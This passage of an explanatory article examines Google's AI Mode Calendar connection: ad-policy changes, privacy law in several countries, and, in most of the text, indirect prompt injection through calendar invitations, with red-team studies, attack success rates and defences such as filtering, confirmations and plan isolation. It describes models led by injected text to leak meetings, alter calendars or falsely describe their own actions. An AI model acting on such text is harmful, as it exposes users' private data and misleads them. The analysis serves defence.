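It is unclear how the change applies to Calendar. The policy's promise names only Drive, Gmail and Photos, as does the new sentence about Search, so read strictly, neither the promise nor its exception covers calendars. Google's *Ads that respect your privacy* contains an older pledge that names the same three services, but it also rules out ads based on what people store in "services like Google Drive", which could include Calendar. If Google treats Calendar like the rest of Workspace, an entry for a trip to Rome could lead to hotel ads after AI Mode has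 used it in an answer.

People can turn off personalized ads separately, unlike training and human review. Google says that if they do so in My Ad Center, it doesn't use their information to personalize ads on sites such as Search and YouTube. They don't have to disconnect Workspace to do this, but if it stays connected, AI Mode will still use the data for answers.

Users can also ask calendar questions in the Gemini app, since Google doesn't use data from there for ads, according to Shah. That may not hold once people can connect the Gemini app to Search, because chats that mention appointments could then come under the terms for Search.

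The policy change shows that Google can change the terms after people connect their accounts, though it does not show that Google has used anyone's calendar to target an ad. Someone who linked Gmail in March, when Google's policy ruled out ads based on Gmail content, was under different terms by the end of October without having changed a setting. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Fast Company Middle East that email is valuable to advertisers because it reveals travel plans, purchases and life events. A calendar reveals many of the same things, along with their dates.

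### Regulators and the exclusion of Europe

anoni.net found no public response to the October policy change from data protection authorities or advocacy groups by 1 November. That was barely two weeks after it took effect, so the silence doesn't suggest that regulators approve.

The legal position probably depends on the country. anoni.net compares rules on marketing in three places, without working out how they would apply to Google:

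- In Taiwan, an organization that uses personal data for marketing must stop when the person objects, and must offer a way to object the first time.
- In mainland China, where the feature isn't available, automated marketing must come with an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or an easy way to refuse.
- South Korea's privacy regulator proposed in 2024 that advertisers could use data about online behavior without consent as long as it didn't identify anyone. It is unclear whether the resulting guidelines are in force.

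For a calendar, the question in Taiwan might be whether an objection to marketing also covers inferences that AI Mode drew from an appointment. Under the Korean proposal, it might be whether a few appointments together identify someone, as the choir practice and the chemotherapy could. Both questions are hypothetical for now, because Google has announced the Calendar connection only for the US.

Google does not appear to have explained why it excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK from Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app, and no European regulator appears to have said that it blocked the feature. Data protection law may be the reason, but EU law can't fully explain the exclusions, because Google also left out Nigeria.

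If Google brought the Calendar connection to the EU, Priya's invitation would raise a legal question as well as an ethical one. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, exempts people who handle personal data for purely private purposes, such as keeping a calendar, but not the companies that provide the tools for doing so. Google would need a legal basis for processing information about Priya, and her friend's consent to the connection would not count as hers. The rules for health data are stricter.

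## Calendar invitations from strangers as a security risk

Priya's invitation gave her friend's assistant information about her. An invitation can also contain text meant to influence the assistant, since the sender writes its title, location and description. Anyone who knows a person's email address can send them an invitation.

Indirect prompt injection is text written by an outsider that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. It is "indirect" because the outsider never types anything into the conversation. When the user asks about their evening, the model looks up the calendar and reads the outsider's text along with the appointments.

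Injected text in an invitation is aimed at the model, so it can work even if the user never opens the invitation. Ordinary invitation spam, by contrast, such as an event announcing a fake prize, does little harm if the user ignores it. Injection also differs from a mistaken request, such as asking AI Mode to add dinner on the wrong Friday, because the user gave that instruction themselves and can recognize the error.

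### What has to go wrong

Four things must be true for an invitation to do harm in this way:

1. An outsider can put text in the user's calendar.
2. AI Mode reads that text while it works on a question.
3. The model does not reliably separate information from instructions.
4. AI Mode can do something harmful as a result.

The first is true of any calendar that accepts invitations automatically. The second is the purpose of the connection, although Google has not said whether AI Mode reads descriptions as well as titles and times. The third is a general weakness of language models. A model receives the user's question and the calendar entries as one sequence of tokens, and it learns which parts to obey only through training. The fourth has been partly true since July, when AI Mode became able to add events.

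Completely removing any one of these would stop the attack. No available remedy does that without a large loss of usefulness, so Google combines several partial ones. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, called the problem "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on".

### Why reading and writing together carry more risk

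Injected text can distort the answers of an assistant that can only read a calendar, for instance by steering the user towards a particular restaurant, and could make one that can only write fill the calendar with junk. An assistant with both kinds of access can copy private information to a place where outsiders can see it. How far this applies to AI Mode depends partly on whether it can invite guests, which Google has left unclear. If it can't, a leak is more likely to happen through a shared calendar.

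To answer the dinner question, AI Mode also reads web pages and business listings written by strangers, and any of them could contain an injection. Connecting a calendar therefore adds a source of untrusted text, and it also means that an injection from the web could expose or change the user's private calendar events.

The most detailed evidence comes from a risk assessment of the Gemini website, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, not AI Mode. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attack scenarios on their own accounts, using invitations, emails and shared documents. The scenarios fall into five classes: corrupting a conversation, corrupting the assistant's long-term memory, misusing a tool, activating another of the assistant's agents, and opening other apps. The researchers scored each threat for impact and likelihood, and reported that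 73 percent posed a high to critical risk. (Their individual ratings come to 10 of 14, or 71 percent.)

Three of the ratings show how much worse a leak is than an unwanted change:

| Harm | Impact | Risk in the 2025 assessment | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding or deleting calendar events | Minor | Medium | Very low |
| Leaking the user's meetings | Severe | Very high | Medium |
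| Leaking the user's emails | Critical | Critical | Medium |

With defences, all 14 risks fell to between very low and medium. These lower ratings are the researchers' estimate for a set of defences they proposed. They did not repeat the attacks after Google's fixes. The estimate is also sensitive to small changes. Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack. With the defences, the average is:

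(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.17

The "unlikely" category ends at an average score of 1.2. Two factors were scored zero on the assumptions that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of the defences and that preparation would take months. If either factor scored one, the average would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the risk of leaked meetings would be high instead of medium.

Google told the researchers that it had strengthened confirmations, made its handling of links safer and improved its detection of injected text, and that it had tested these changes internally. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed another flaw, which let attackers use a calendar invitation to make Gemini expose a user's private meetings, and that Google had since mitigated it.

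### Keeping strangers' invitations off the calendar

The simplest defence is to keep strangers' invitations off the calendar. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three settings, which let Calendar add invitations from everyone, only those from known senders, or only those the user has answered by email. Known senders are people in the user's contacts or organization, or whom the user has interacted with before.

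Google introduced the known-sender option as a way to prevent spam in *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). It may now be the default. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a help page from the scheduling company Calendly, describes it that way, but Google's own page does not name a default. People who connect a calendar should check the setting, which affects only new invitations.

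Filtering by sender has gaps. A known sender may be someone the user emailed once, or a friend whose account an attacker has taken over. Blocked invitations still arrive by email. If one Workspace connection covers both Gmail and Calendar, as the instructions for disconnecting suggest, AI Mode could find the same text in the inbox. Google also keeps invitations that are not yet visible on the calendar, because users can choose to show them to people who share the calendar. It is unclear whether AI Mode can see these pending invitations.

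Restricting invitations also keeps some real appointments off the calendar. If a new client proposes a call at 20:30 and the user hasn't accepted it, the calendar shows a free evening and AI Mode may suggest the tasting menu. The known-sender setting can also reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. The strictest setting gives more protection, but it keeps even a colleague's routine meeting off the calendar until the user replies.

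### Training the model to resist

Google trains Gemini on simulated attacks so that it learns to ignore instructions hidden in data, a process the company calls model hardening. Gavish wrote that hardening had made attacks succeed less often without making the model less efficient at routine work, but gave no success rates.

Outside researchers Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) held a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which 464 people made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound for this kind of attack. More capable models were only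 slightly more resistant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both capable and vulnerable.

Results for Gemini 3 models don't show a clear improvement. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, with no added defences, 23.2 percent of 799 attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20.2 percent of 94 attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash. Because the second sample is so small, its margin of error is at least 8 points, and the two models may be equally vulnerable. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, 41.9 percent of attacks succeeded. These rates are higher than those in the competition, but the tasks and attacks were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of which models improved.

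How a product handles incoming text also matters. *LivePI* (2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with injections from several kinds of source. Injections in group chats worked against all five, which suggests that the surrounding software was partly at fault. Those in emails succeeded 2 to 20 percent of the time. A model's results with emails therefore may not hold for calendar entries in AI Mode.

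Other companies' models show that training can achieve more, though a low rate per attempt can be misleading. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures that appear to be Anthropic's own. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. If every attempt against Sol had an independent 3.1 percent chance, the result for 15 would be higher:

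1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 38 percent

So repeating the attack raised the success rate less than it would have if the attempts were independent, probably because the attack always fails in some situations. Repetition still multiplied the success rate by more than six, and a stranger can send 15 invitations with almost no effort.

Training doesn't fully protect a model's usefulness either. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was less susceptible than most models, at 8.4 percent, but the share of user tasks it completed fell from 75.0 to 52.6 percent when injected text was present. Gemini 2.5 Flash's completion rate fell from 60.0 to 46.1 percent. A model may refuse to follow a stranger's instructions but still be distracted by them and fail to give the user a useful answer about tonight's plans.

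All the Gemini results here are for models older than Gemini 4 Hydrogen, AI Mode's default since November.

### Filtering text before the model reads it

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes filters, or classifiers, for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. These separate programs look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before Gemini uses the content. Google also adds reminders around the content, telling the model to do the user's task and ignore any other instructions. Finally, Google removes suspicious links from Gemini's answers and doesn't display images from outside addresses, because loading either could send data to an attacker.

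Malicious instructions are hard to filter out of invitations because ordinary invitations are full of instructions for guests, such as "Please confirm by Friday and bring the signed forms." A filter that deleted every such sentence would make many descriptions useless, while a looser filter would let through malicious text that reads like a normal request.

Filters therefore sometimes block too much. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may leave suspicious content out of a response or not respond at all. One missing message may hardly matter in an email summary, but in the dinner example, wrongly filtering out the 20:30 call would turn a correct answer into a bad one. Gemini in Workspace tells users when it has excluded content for security reasons, and that notice matters even more in a calendar answer, because an excluded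 appointment looks like free time.

### Asking the user before acting

Confirmation addresses the fourth condition, because injected text can't change anything until the user agrees. In Google's example, a user asks the Gemini app to delete all of Saturday's events, and the app lists the three it found and asks for approval. Google says that risky operations like this "may" trigger a confirmation request, but it does not say that adding an event does.

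The confirmation has to come from the calendar program's record of the proposed change, because a manipulated model can describe its own actions falsely. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, most attacks had to leave no sign in the model's final answer. The confirmation box should show the guests, description, calendar and time, since "Add dinner to your calendar?" would not reveal an unexpected guest.

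An extra tap is little trouble for one dinner, but someone who adds ten events a week will soon approve them without reading, which weakens the protection. Nassi and colleagues recommend a related measure, a countdown with a cancel button, only as a last resort, because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Confirmation also doesn't prevent a distorted restaurant list, because giving an answer makes no change that the user would need to approve.

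### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Training and filters are meant to keep the model from being fooled. Another approach is to build the system so that a fooled model can't do much harm.

Suppose a user asks AI Mode to find a gap tonight and add dinner. Before reading the calendar, the system could write a plan from that request alone: read tonight's events, find the gap, and create one event with no guests. This design protects the choice of actions better than the accuracy of the result. Text in an invitation could still give a false time, but it couldn't add a guest or a second event, because the plan has no step for either.

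*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system that labels data by origin and applies rules to each tool call. A rule could let AI Mode create an event from the user's own words but block it from copying another meeting's details into an event that outsiders can read. Ordinary permissions are too coarse to make this distinction. If an assistant is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can make it leak private data in a plausible message, and permission to create events carries the same risk.

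A fixed plan makes the system less flexible. It can't handle a request like "Do whatever Sam asks for in the invitation", because the right actions depend on text the system hasn't read yet. Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. CaMeL expresses its plans in a restricted form of the programming language Python, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that even this is too flexible for strong guarantees and recommends a language designed for security.

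Google uses a similar but simpler design in Workspace, restricting combinations of tool calls through what Gavish calls tool chaining policies. Nassi and colleagues propose a strict version, in which an assistant needs the user's confirmation before an operation that involves outside data. In the dinner conversation, AI Mode has read the calendar and many web pages before the user says "put it in my calendar", so the strict rule would require confirmation for almost every event of this kind.

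Giving AI Mode only an event's start and end times would keep private titles out of its answers. It would also be an easy safeguard against strangers' invitations, because times are numbers and can't contain instructions. But without the location, AI Mode couldn't work out the journey between appointments.

### Which defences Google has confirmed for AI Mode

Google's 2025 and 2026 posts together describe training, filters, confirmations and tool chaining rules as defences for Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app. Neither post mentions AI Mode, so Google has not confirmed in them that any of these defences protects the Calendar connection in Search.

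Model hardening changes Gemini itself, so it probably carries over, at least in part, to AI Mode, which runs on Gemini. Filters and confirmation screens are part of the software around the model, so Google would have to add them to Search separately. It may well have done so, given how much work it has put into them elsewhere.

Calendar's invitation settings are the one defence users can set themselves, whichever assistant reads the calendar. Users can also add a harmless event through AI Mode to see whether it asks for confirmation first. Google's confirmations depend on context, so even if AI Mode doesn't ask before this simple request, it might still ask before a riskier one.
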